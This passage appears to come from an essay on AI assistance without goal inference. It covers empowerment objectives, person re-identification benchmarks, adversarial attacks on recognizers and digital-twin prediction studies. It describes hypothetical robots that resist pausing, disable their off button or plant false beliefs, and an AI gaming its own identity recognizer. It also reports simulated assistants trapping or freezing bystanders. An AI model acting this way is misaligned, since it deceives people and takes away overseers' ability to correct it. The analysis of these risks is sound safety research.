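Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this measure into a method called assistance via empowerment. In their grid simulation, heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a particular space. A helper can move the blocks but can't see the goal. Some versions of the helper inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another maximized the person's empowerment. The person reached the goal in this share of 100 trials:

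| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from all possible spaces | 90% | 50% |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues that could correct the helper's mistake. The empowerment helper avoided this but was slower. In the center, the person needed 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment helper, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inference helper chose between two candidates that included the right one. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference works better when the possible goals are few and known.

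They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot earned a bonus for this variation, and 17% when it didn't. The bonus led the copilot to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both copilots also earned rewards for landing at the right site, even though they couldn't see where it was, so the study doesn't cleanly test helping without goals.

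*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more complicated settings. It uses "effective empowerment", which is how much information a person's actions carry about future states when the person behaves as usual, rather than the maximum they could carry. The helper learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action, and is rewarded according to how much knowing the action improves the prediction.

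They tested the helper in the video game Overcooked with a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for a helper that inferred the cook's reward function. In the other two kitchens it scored 72 against 60 and 8.4 against 6.0. However, the reward-inferring helper was a weak baseline, because a helper that acted at random outscored it in two of the three kitchens. This comparison and the one by Du and colleagues also predate AssistanceZero, which handled far more possible goals than earlier assistants.

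Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program. During training, a language model estimates how likely each stretch of existing code is, and the assistant learns to stop before the combined probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 16 (0.0625) and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The combined probability is 0.72 for the first two pieces but 0.036 for all three, so the assistant learns to stop after the second and leave the next decision to the programmer.

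In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they accepted. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right moment. But the assistant learns when to stop from predictions of what a programmer will type, so it still relies on predicting behavior, even though it doesn't infer goals. The study also didn't compare it with an assistant that does.

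### When someone has a definite aim

Having more options doesn't help someone who has already chosen one. Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere. This prevented the landing that the player wanted. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and will have fewer choices of vacation afterward. An assistant that protected those choices would work against the family.

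Effective empowerment also gives too little credit for helping people whose choices are predictable. If Ms. A goes out to the garden at three every afternoon without fail, seeing her do it gives an observer zero bits of information, so the robot gets no credit at that moment for keeping the garden door clear. It would get more credit if she hesitated between the garden and the sitting room.

Myers and colleagues prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a person some average reward if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. This assumption doesn't hold for Ms. A, who is far more likely to want to be in bed than on the roof.

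Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that a robot that maximizes a person's empowerment can leave her unable to achieve her goal. In their example, she has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give her either controls that achieve any of the four goals or a panel of seven useless switches. With the panel, she can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the controls, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, so there are 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. The robot gives her the panel because it provides more empowerment.

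They also show why it isn't enough for outcomes to depend on the person's goal. Suppose Ms. A has two possible goals and her controls achieve the one she is pursuing 90% of the time. Under their assumptions, the outcomes carry 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the outcome meant for the other, the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants.

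### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure that refers to goals but doesn't require the robot to know which goal a person has. For each goal the person might have, the robot estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

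*V*(*g*) is the probability that Ms. A reaches goal *g*, and the sum is over all possible goals. The setting *ζ* is greater than 1, usually 2, which gives more weight to reliable options. If Ms. A can reach four goals for certain, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she would reach each of them only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. If the four goals in the switch-panel example are the only ones that count, the useful controls score 2 bits and the panel gets the lowest possible score.

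The robot combines several people's power in a way that protects those who have little. A person's *X* is the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals they can reach. With the recommended settings, the robot tries to keep the total of 1/*X* over all people low. If Ms. A and her daughter can each reach two goals, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves Ms. A with only one, her share alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however many goals her daughter can reach.

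The robot also considers future power and maximizes it "softly", choosing better plans more often but not always the best one. With the settings in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, if one plan scores −1 and another −2, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose the first. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximization could push those to an extreme. Soft maximization lowers the optimization pressure, but nobody has shown how low it has to be.

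The experiment was small. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid, and the robot counted every open space as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### What the robot must know about people

The robot doesn't need Ms. A's actual goal, but its designers have to supply a good deal of other information:

- a list of the humans whose power counts
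- the goals that each of them might have
- how reliably each person picks a good action, how often they act from habit, and what those habits are
- what each person expects the others to do

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) explicitly assume a model of how people behave given their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the designers supply this model, the planner, and the robot no longer has to find the reward function. This makes the problem easier because the designers can test the planner, for example by asking Ms. A to make tea and seeing whether she manages it.

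Errors in the planner still matter. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options the robot should offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The number is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β is the person's reliability, as in the noisily rational model. With ζ at 2, a β of 2 gives about 6 options and a β of 3 gives about 19. If the designers think Ms. A's β is 3 when it is really 2, she gets 19 buttons and presses the one she wants only 29% of the time. Even with the correct 6 buttons, she would succeed 60% of the time, because the measure allows some mistakes in exchange for more choice.

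A stroke could lower her β overnight. To detect this from her everyday behavior, the robot would have to infer what she was trying to do, which the design was meant to avoid. It could instead ask her to do a few set tasks, but it would first need a reason to suspect a change.

The list of possible goals is at least as important. Heitzig and Potham require it to cover every state of the world, so designers have to decide which differences between states count as different goals. In the switch-panel example, 64 final settings are reachable in three steps. If the designers counted each as a goal, the panel would score 6 bits and the useful controls only about 2.3, so the robot would choose the panel again. Designers therefore need a rough idea of what people care about. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking it from language models, which have learned statistically what people in general tend to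 want.

A robot of this kind has little reason to change what Ms. A wants, since it counts all her possible goals anyway, but it may have a reason to change what she believes. Heitzig and Potham point out that it might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs made them cooperate better and so reach more goals. The robot would usually let her pause it, but not if it expected her to do so often or considered its own help too valuable. It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently end its help. If the robot overestimated how much it was helping, she could find it very hard to get rid of the robot.

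### People left out of the objective

An assistant can give one person more options by taking them from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a small simulated grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and gave another kind the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. This happened in the following shares of 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

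| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because opening the corner would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander moved near the user.

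The assistant that knew the user's goal also harmed bystanders, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment. It did about as badly as the empowerment assistant in the first two conditions and much worse in the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander to prevent interference, while empowerment was already calculated as if the bystander moved at random. The percentages don't show how often such harm would happen in a real home, since all the people were simulated and the program that generated the layouts was designed to place boxes around the user.

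One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant has to recognize every bystander and know what each can do.

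Heitzig and Potham include everyone from the start, so their design depends heavily on the list of humans, but they leave open who belongs on it. If the robot's test for a person missed Ms. A's nurse, it would give no weight to the options the nurse lost. Counting too many people would also be a problem, because the objective gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. Suppose a company persuaded the robot that a chatbot with a single option was a person. Giving the chatbot a second option would lower the total of 1/*X* by 1/2, while doubling Ms. A's options from four to eight would lower it by only 1/8. The robot would then have a strong reason to work for the chatbot instead of Ms. A.

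### Predictions the robot still needs

These experiments show that a machine can often be useful without predicting what someone wants. It still has to predict what people can do, how they choose and which differences between outcomes they might care about, but these predictions are easier to make and check than predictions of Ms. A's considered wishes.

But people mean more by being in control of their lives than having many options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, centers its definition on a person's own values. By that definition, an assistant that replaces Ms. A's judgment with its own disempowers her even if she can still do everything she could before. To detect this, the robot would need to know something about her values.

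Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which the robot starts by counting all goals equally and gives more weight to likely ones as it learns about the person. If it learned slowly, it would mostly keep her options open, and if it learned quickly, it would behave more like the machine in an assistance game. Du and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which a helper that had mistakenly blocked the person's true goal could switch to empowerment and unblock it. Empowerment seems most useful as a default for cases like the fallen bookcase, where helping takes nothing away from anyone. If Ms. A is deciding whether to give up her house for a place in a care home, either choice closes off some options, and the robot can't tell which ones to protect without asking her or predicting what she wants.

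## Recognizing the same person across cameras

The designs so far either assume that a system can find the right person or leave the task to a component that nobody has built. Since the 2000s, computer-vision researchers have worked on one part of this problem, called re-identification, in which a system matches images of the same person taken by different cameras or at different times. It is used mainly for surveillance, such as searching many cameras for a missing person.

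### From an image to a match

A search compares a query, an image of one person cut out of a camera frame, with a gallery, the collection of images to search. A neural network turns each image into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that are the coordinates of a point. The system measures the distance from the query's point to every point in the gallery and returns the nearest images first. For Ms. A's robot, the query could be the figure now in the hall, and the gallery could be a few dozen photographs of Ms. A, her daughter and the nurse.

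The network has to place two pictures of one person close together even when the light, pose and background differ. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, describes the usual training, which combines two exercises. In one, the network has to say which of the training people an image shows. In the other, it compares three images: an anchor *a*, another image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of someone else. The penalty for each trio is:

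L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a margin, often 0.3. Suppose two pictures of one woman are 0.5 apart and a picture of a stranger is 0.6 from the first. The stranger's picture is farther away, as it should be, but by less than the margin, so the penalty is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2, and training adjusts the network. If the distances become 0.4 and 0.8, the gap exceeds the margin and the penalty is zero.

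The network therefore learns which differences between pictures tend to indicate different people, without needing a definition of any particular person. Researchers test it on people who were not in the training data. The robot's makers could add a new nurse to the gallery with a few photographs and no further training, far less work than recording years of someone's choices.

### Scoring a search

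*Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, a survey by Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), defines the two scores that researchers usually report. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first image returned shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for where the other correct images appear in the results.

To calculate average precision, researchers go down the ranked list, stop at each correct image, and note what fraction of the images so far are correct. They then average these fractions. Suppose the gallery holds two pictures of Ms. A and the system returns them at ranks 1 and 3. One image out of one is correct at rank 1, and two out of three are correct at rank 3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. If the second picture had come at rank 10, the average precision would be (1 + 2/10) ÷ 2 = 0.60, although rank-1 accuracy would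 be the same for both searches. The mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all queries, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

A system with high rank-1 accuracy and low mAP usually finds the easiest picture of a person but ranks the harder ones low. That may be enough for a robot that has good photographs of everyone in the house.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

The most common benchmark, Market-1501, has about 32,700 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on a university campus in Beijing. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) describes the standard test, in which a system runs 3,368 queries against 15,913 gallery images. MSMT17 is larger and harder, with about 126,000 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, at different times of day and in different weather.

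Market-1501 is close to solved when the training and test images come from the same cameras. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reaches a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5%. But a robot's makers can't train on the cameras and lighting of every home it will enter. *DiffReID* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (Li, Gong and Zhang, 2026) each test one method on familiar cameras and on cameras that supplied no training images. The table lists their results alongside the best ones in the 2025 survey and those in *AIDA-ReID* (Iqbal, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

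| Method and training images | Market-1501 rank-1 | Market-1501 mAP | MSMT17 rank-1 | MSMT17 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, same cameras | 96.1% | 91.5 | 91.2% | 79.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, only the other dataset | 82.5% | 54.2 | 51.5% | 24.6 |
| Li and colleagues, same cameras | 94.9% | 88.2 | 89.0% | 72.2 |
| Li and colleagues, only the other dataset | 82.7% | 59.5 | 56.8% | 27.6 |
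| Li and colleagues, three other datasets | 86.1% | 66.7 | 63.1% | 34.5 |
| Best in Lee and colleagues, three other datasets | 91.2% | 79.5 | 57.8% | 27.8 |
| Iqbal and colleagues, two other datasets | 89.7% | 76.8 | 57.8% | 39.9 |

Wang and colleagues' method lost 14 points of rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 and 40 points on MSMT17 when tested on unfamiliar cameras. In nearly half of the MSMT17 searches, the first image returned showed the wrong person. More varied training data helps, and methods have improved quickly. In one of the survey's tests on unfamiliar cameras, mAP on Market-1501 rose from 34.6 for a 2020 method to 77.1 for a 2024 method.

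The mAP of 39.9 on MSMT17 would be the best in the table for unfamiliar cameras, but it deserves less weight than the others. Iqbal and colleagues swap the MSMT17 scores of at least two rival methods with scores on another dataset. Their own results are also odd. The right person comes first in 57.8% of searches and appears among the first five images in 58.1%, but the second figure is normally much higher than the first.

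The drop occurs partly because a network can learn the place along with the person. Lee and colleagues mapped which parts of each picture two of the surveyed models relied on. One often gave too much weight to the background, occasionally more than to the person, much as the classifier in the tank parable relied on the weather. The other focused on the person and scored somewhat better on MSMT17 (21.7 mAP versus 18.8), but it tended to miss useful details such as backpacks.

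The largest drop comes from Balasubramanian, who compared 11 models on nine datasets. A small specialized network had an mAP of 83.6 on Market-1501 but 3.4 on MSMT17. Balasubramanian concludes that the network was overfitted to Market-1501, although the paper is inconsistent about which dataset it was trained on. General models trained on captioned web images did badly on surveillance pictures but better than the specialized models on photographs of celebrities. This is probably because their training images included those celebrities, so they would not have the same advantage with Ms. A.

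A system can recover some of the loss if it trains on images from the new cameras, even when nobody has labeled who is in them. *MDA framework* (2026) lists four methods of this kind that reach an mAP of 81 to 83 on Market-1501 after learning from labeled images in MSMT17. They reach only about 30 to 32 on MSMT17 after learning from labeled images in Market-1501. Ms. A's robot could gather unlabeled images in its first week at her home, but it would have to train partly on its own guesses about who was in each one, and some would be wrong.

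Training these models doesn't take much equipment. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used a single graphics card. The labeled data is harder to get, since someone has to establish thousands of times that figures on two different cameras are the same person.

### A change of clothes

The standard benchmarks mostly leave out changes of clothes, which happen in every home. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) points out that the people in Market-1501 hardly change their clothes, because the images cover a short period. *Not All Starting Points Are Equal* (2025) therefore classes the benchmark as short-term re-identification, which resembles following someone through a train station. A network can do very well on such a test by learning to recognize clothes.

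Other datasets measure how much this matters. PRCC shows 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC shows 152 people in up to 14. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) reports results for one model with and without a change of clothes:

| Dataset | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, different clothes | mAP, same clothes | mAP, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 100% | 68.0% | 99.5 | 60.0 |
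| LTCC | 89.2% | 53.6% | 75.4 | 27.2 |

When people change clothes, *QA-ReID* (2026) reaches 64.1% on PRCC and 42.9% on LTCC. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* is nearly perfect on Market-1501, but its mAP on PRCC is 46.2 when clothes change. Both models' results with changed clothes are good for the field.

Clothes are excellent evidence of identity when people haven't changed them, so ignoring clothes altogether doesn't solve the problem. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* shows a method designed for outfit changes missing people who were wearing the same thing as before, and a standard method picking strangers in similar clothes. The paper's own model learns separate representations of a person's identity and outfit, and the user specifies whether to expect a change. If the user wrongly specifies that clothes have stayed the same, rank-1 accuracy falls by about six points on PRCC and by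 three to four on LTCC. A robot would have to work out for itself whether Ms. A had changed clothes since breakfast, or use a neutral setting that assumes neither.

A household is easier than these tests in one respect. The robot chooses among a few residents and visitors instead of the 70 or so people in each test set, so it has fewer chances to pick the wrong one. It might still confuse two people who dress alike.

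### Months between images

Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, used a dataset that comes closer to the robot's situation. Seven cameras recorded 22 people in an office over seven months, and the participants changed clothes between sessions. The researchers took two specialized models that had never seen these people or cameras. They then added a vision-language model, a general AI model that handles both images and text, as a judge. Each specialist proposed its nearest images, and when the two disagreed about who the person was, the judge compared up to 16 candidates and put them in order. Rank-1 accuracy changed as follows:

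| Test | Better specialist alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, person leaves and returns | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Different days | 35.5% | 46.9% |

The judge improved every score despite having no training in re-identification. With only 22 people, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 9 to 17 points. The combined system was still wrong in more than half of the searches in the last row.

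A robot could ask "Is that you?" before doing anything important whenever the two specialist models pick different people, which happened in 60% of searches. When the models picked the same person, they were right 75% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time in the hardest test. A robot that didn't ask in those cases would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

These datasets cover changes of camera, clothes and season. A stroke that altered Ms. A's face, posture and walk would be a different kind of change, so a good score on any of these datasets is weak evidence that the robot would still recognize her.

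### Distant views and strangers

People are harder to match across cameras when one camera is above them or far away. A drone may see mostly hair and shoulders, while the gallery shows the same person from the front. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, describes an early dataset for matching aerial images to ground-level ones that had only 1,217 queries and 4,244 gallery images. There is therefore less evidence about these views than about those from ordinary cameras. *GaitFace* (2026) lists problems that distance causes, including low resolution, motion blur and atmospheric distortion. It introduces a dataset that pairs close-up face photographs with long-range video of the same people, because existing data covered only part of the problem. A robot with one camera near the ceiling would face a mild version of these problems.

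A bigger gap between tests and reality is that real cameras also see people who aren't in the gallery. The usual test is closed, meaning every query has a correct match in the gallery, so the system only has to rank the images. If a burglar walked into Ms. A's hall, a system built for this test would return whichever member of the household the burglar resembled most. The vision-language judge would do the same, because it is told to rank the candidates and can't answer "none of these".

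*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* calls the harder version open-world re-identification. It requires a threshold, a distance beyond which the system reports no match. A stricter threshold rejects more strangers but also rejects Ms. A more often. Rank-1 accuracy and mAP don't measure this trade-off, so a robot's makers couldn't use them to determine how often it would mistake a stranger for her.

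### Cooperative photographs

Face recognition researchers have measured that trade-off for years, and they get much better results because they work with better images. In a passport or police photograph, the person stands close to the camera, faces it and holds still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from companies around the world on millions of such pictures.

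In a 2018 NIST evaluation using 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, the most accurate algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. The leading algorithms have improved further in NIST's later tests. Asking Ms. A to look at the camera for a second could help her robot more than a better network would, but only while she is able and willing to cooperate.

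Accuracy also varies between groups of people. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka at NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million images. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, the rate of false matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. With good application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also generally higher for women than for men, and higher for the elderly and children than for middle-aged adults.

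The differences in false non-matches were much smaller, usually less than a factor of three. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. A robot's makers would still have to check their own algorithm, because an average over all users could hide a high error rate for people like Ms. A, an elderly woman.

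### How a low error rate can mislead

Even a low false match rate can produce several false matches per search, because the rate applies to each comparison and a search makes many. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, searching a gallery of 10,000 people produces about 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 false matches.

Suppose a security company watches for people on a list of 10,000, and its system gets 999 out of every 1,000 comparisons right. If the person on camera is really on the list in one search out of a hundred, then a hundred searches produce about 1,000 false matches and at most one true one, so more than 99.9% of the alerts are wrong. Reducing the false alerts to about one in a hundred searches would require a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and about half of the alerts would still be false.

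The calculation treats all strangers as equally likely to match, but false matches are concentrated among people who look alike. The false matches an operator sees therefore tend to be persuasive. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may also dismiss a real one.

Recognition is easier in a home, but repeated comparisons have a similar effect there. If visitors walk past the robot ten times a day and it compares them with its pictures of Ms. A once each time, it makes 3,650 comparisons a year. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it would mistake a visitor for her about four times a year. If the rate were ten times higher for people who resemble her in age, sex and origin, it would make this mistake about 37 times a year, or once every ten days. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the robot does after a match. Four errors a year would do no harm if it only greets the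 visitor, but they might if it hands over Ms. A's heart medication.

### Deliberate deception

The errors described so far were accidental, but people can also deceive cameras deliberately. Researchers have demonstrated ways to go undetected, to go unrecognized, and to be mistaken for someone else.

A person can avoid being recognized by defeating the person detector, the program that finds human figures before recognition begins. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed pattern for a person to hold. When they added the pattern digitally to photographs, a widely used detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found in the originals, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise. They also filmed the printed version hiding a person from the detector. A burglar with such a pattern would be missing from the records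 of Ms. A's robot, rather than misidentified in them.

Attacks on re-identification work both digitally and physically. In a 2020 digital test, barely noticeable changes to images cut the accuracy of one of the best systems of the time from 91.8% to 1.4%. A physical test better indicates what an intruder could do. *advPattern* (2019) used patterns on clothing to reduce rank-1 accuracy for the wearer from 87.9% to 27.1%. With a different pattern, the system mistook the wearer for a chosen target in 47.1% of searches.

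*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that face recognition can be fooled. Researchers wore printed eyeglass frames in front of a camera, and the system mistook one of them, a man, for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images. For other pairs of wearer and target, the share ranged from about 16% to 100%. The system had only a small set of people to choose from, and the researchers knew exactly how it worked. An outsider would usually have neither advantage, although attacks designed for one network often work to some extent on another.

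In 2020, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik found that two standard ways of making image classifiers robust did little against physical attacks such as the eyeglass frames. Training the classifier on images that contained deceptive patches helped much more. But this training protects mainly against attacks similar to those in the training set, and the underlying weakness was still present in the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026.

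Simpler tricks, such as holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, need different defenses. In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs for detecting such tricks in ordinary camera images and found that none was best against every type. An inexpensive depth sensor defeats a flat photograph. A robot could also require a second kind of evidence, such as a door code or a call to the daughter's phone, before doing anything a burglar would want. An attacker would then have to defeat two unrelated checks.

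### Putting a recognizer inside a goal

The strongest reason to ground an AI's goals in recognition is that people can usually check whether an identification is correct, which they can't do for a prediction of someone's considered wishes. Anyone who was in the kitchen can say whether the woman in the picture is Ms. A. Researchers can therefore build test sets, discover that a method fails on new cameras, and see whether the next one does better. The rise in mAP from 34.6 to 77.1 depended on that feedback.

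Market-1501 records people walking across a campus, and nothing in the test gains from making the network misidentify them. In the attacks, a few researchers with ordinary computers did search for ways to fool the network. They were limited to patterns that a person can carry or wear, and they still succeeded in a large share of cases. A powerful AI that gained from having its recognizer report "Ms. A" could search much longer, with full access to the network and control over what its camera sees. This is the smiley-face argument again, and the attack results suggest that the search would succeed against today's recognizers.

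Designers can reduce this danger by using recognition only to decide whose instructions the robot follows, rather than as something for it to maximize. The robot then has less incentive to influence what the recognizer reports. Some incentive remains if the robot is rewarded for completing instructions, because it gains whenever someone with easy requests is mistaken for Ms. A. It could therefore get more reward by checking less carefully who is speaking. To prevent this, designers could keep the recognizer and its threshold in a separate system that the robot can't modify, and have people check a sample of the recognizer's decisions.

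The gallery needs the same protection. Ms. A will look different in five years, so the robot must add new pictures of her, and the convenient way is to add any picture it recognizes as her. Suppose it mistakes the nurse for Ms. A one evening and stores the image. The nurse's next picture now has a close match under Ms. A's name, which makes the same mistake more likely and may add another wrong image. After a few months, the gallery could match both women. Hibbard's 2004 design had a similar loop. Here the fix is fairly easy, because the daughter can check the new pictures once a month and delete any that aren't of her mother.

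## Predicting the answers and choices of individual people

Researchers can check a prediction of what someone will say or do as easily as they can check a face match. Since 2024, several groups have tested such predictions using language models and large numbers of volunteers. These researchers did not search for outcomes that the model would score highly, unlike developers who train a chatbot to maximize predicted approval. The results therefore show how well prediction works under almost no optimization pressure.

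### Simulating a thousand Americans

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours, following a script by sociologists and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They also took a personality test, took part in five psychology experiments and played five economic games for real money. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

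Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview, because nobody can expect a model to predict people's answers much better than they can repeat them. The adjusted score divides the share of a person's answers that the simulation predicted correctly by the share that the person repeated. The simulations predicted 68.85% of answers correctly and the participants repeated 81.25% of theirs, for an adjusted score of 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had an adjusted score of 71%.

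The interview is far easier to collect than years of recorded choices. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. In a 2026 revision that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

However, an adjusted score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score well without knowing anything about the person. The revision compares several kinds of prediction on 132 of the survey questions. In this table, the last column shows how far each one gets from a blind guess (0%) to the participants' own consistency (100%):

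| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Adjusted score | Progress beyond a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 57.2% | 73% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 58.6% | 74% | 6% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 87% | 51% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 91% | 68% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews clearly helped, but about half of the gap remained. Accuracy also varied by topic, with the interview simulations getting 80% of the questions about background and work right, compared with 61% of those about confidence in institutions. The transcripts directly stated about one in ten of the answers and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more, so some answers took little insight to predict.

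Choices with money at stake were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error in the economic games was between 0.27 and 0.29, regardless of what information about the person they were given. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the models' tendency to choose whatever earns the most. A robot that had interviewed Ms. A might therefore have a record of what she says about generosity and still misjudge how much she would give away.

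Three of the researchers have since cofounded a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Accurate on average, weak on individuals

A model of a particular person is often called a digital twin. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 holds more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its creators reported that twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% after the same kind of adjustment. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared people's responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

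They used two scores, accuracy and correlation. To calculate accuracy, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no relationship.

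| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model given more than 500 of a person's answers was only 0.014 more accurate than one given no information about the person. The correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as that between height and intelligence.

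A model can have high accuracy and still predict individual differences poorly. Suppose Ms. A and three neighbors rate a local day center 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92, but its predictions don't show which of them would enjoy the center most. Another model predicts 5, 6, 6 and 7. It is off by two points every time, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real ratings. The twins were closer to the first model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more similar to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

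This is a serious weakness for Ms. A's robot. The robot needs a model of her to capture how she differs from most people her age. Even without one, it can know that most of them like a warm room.

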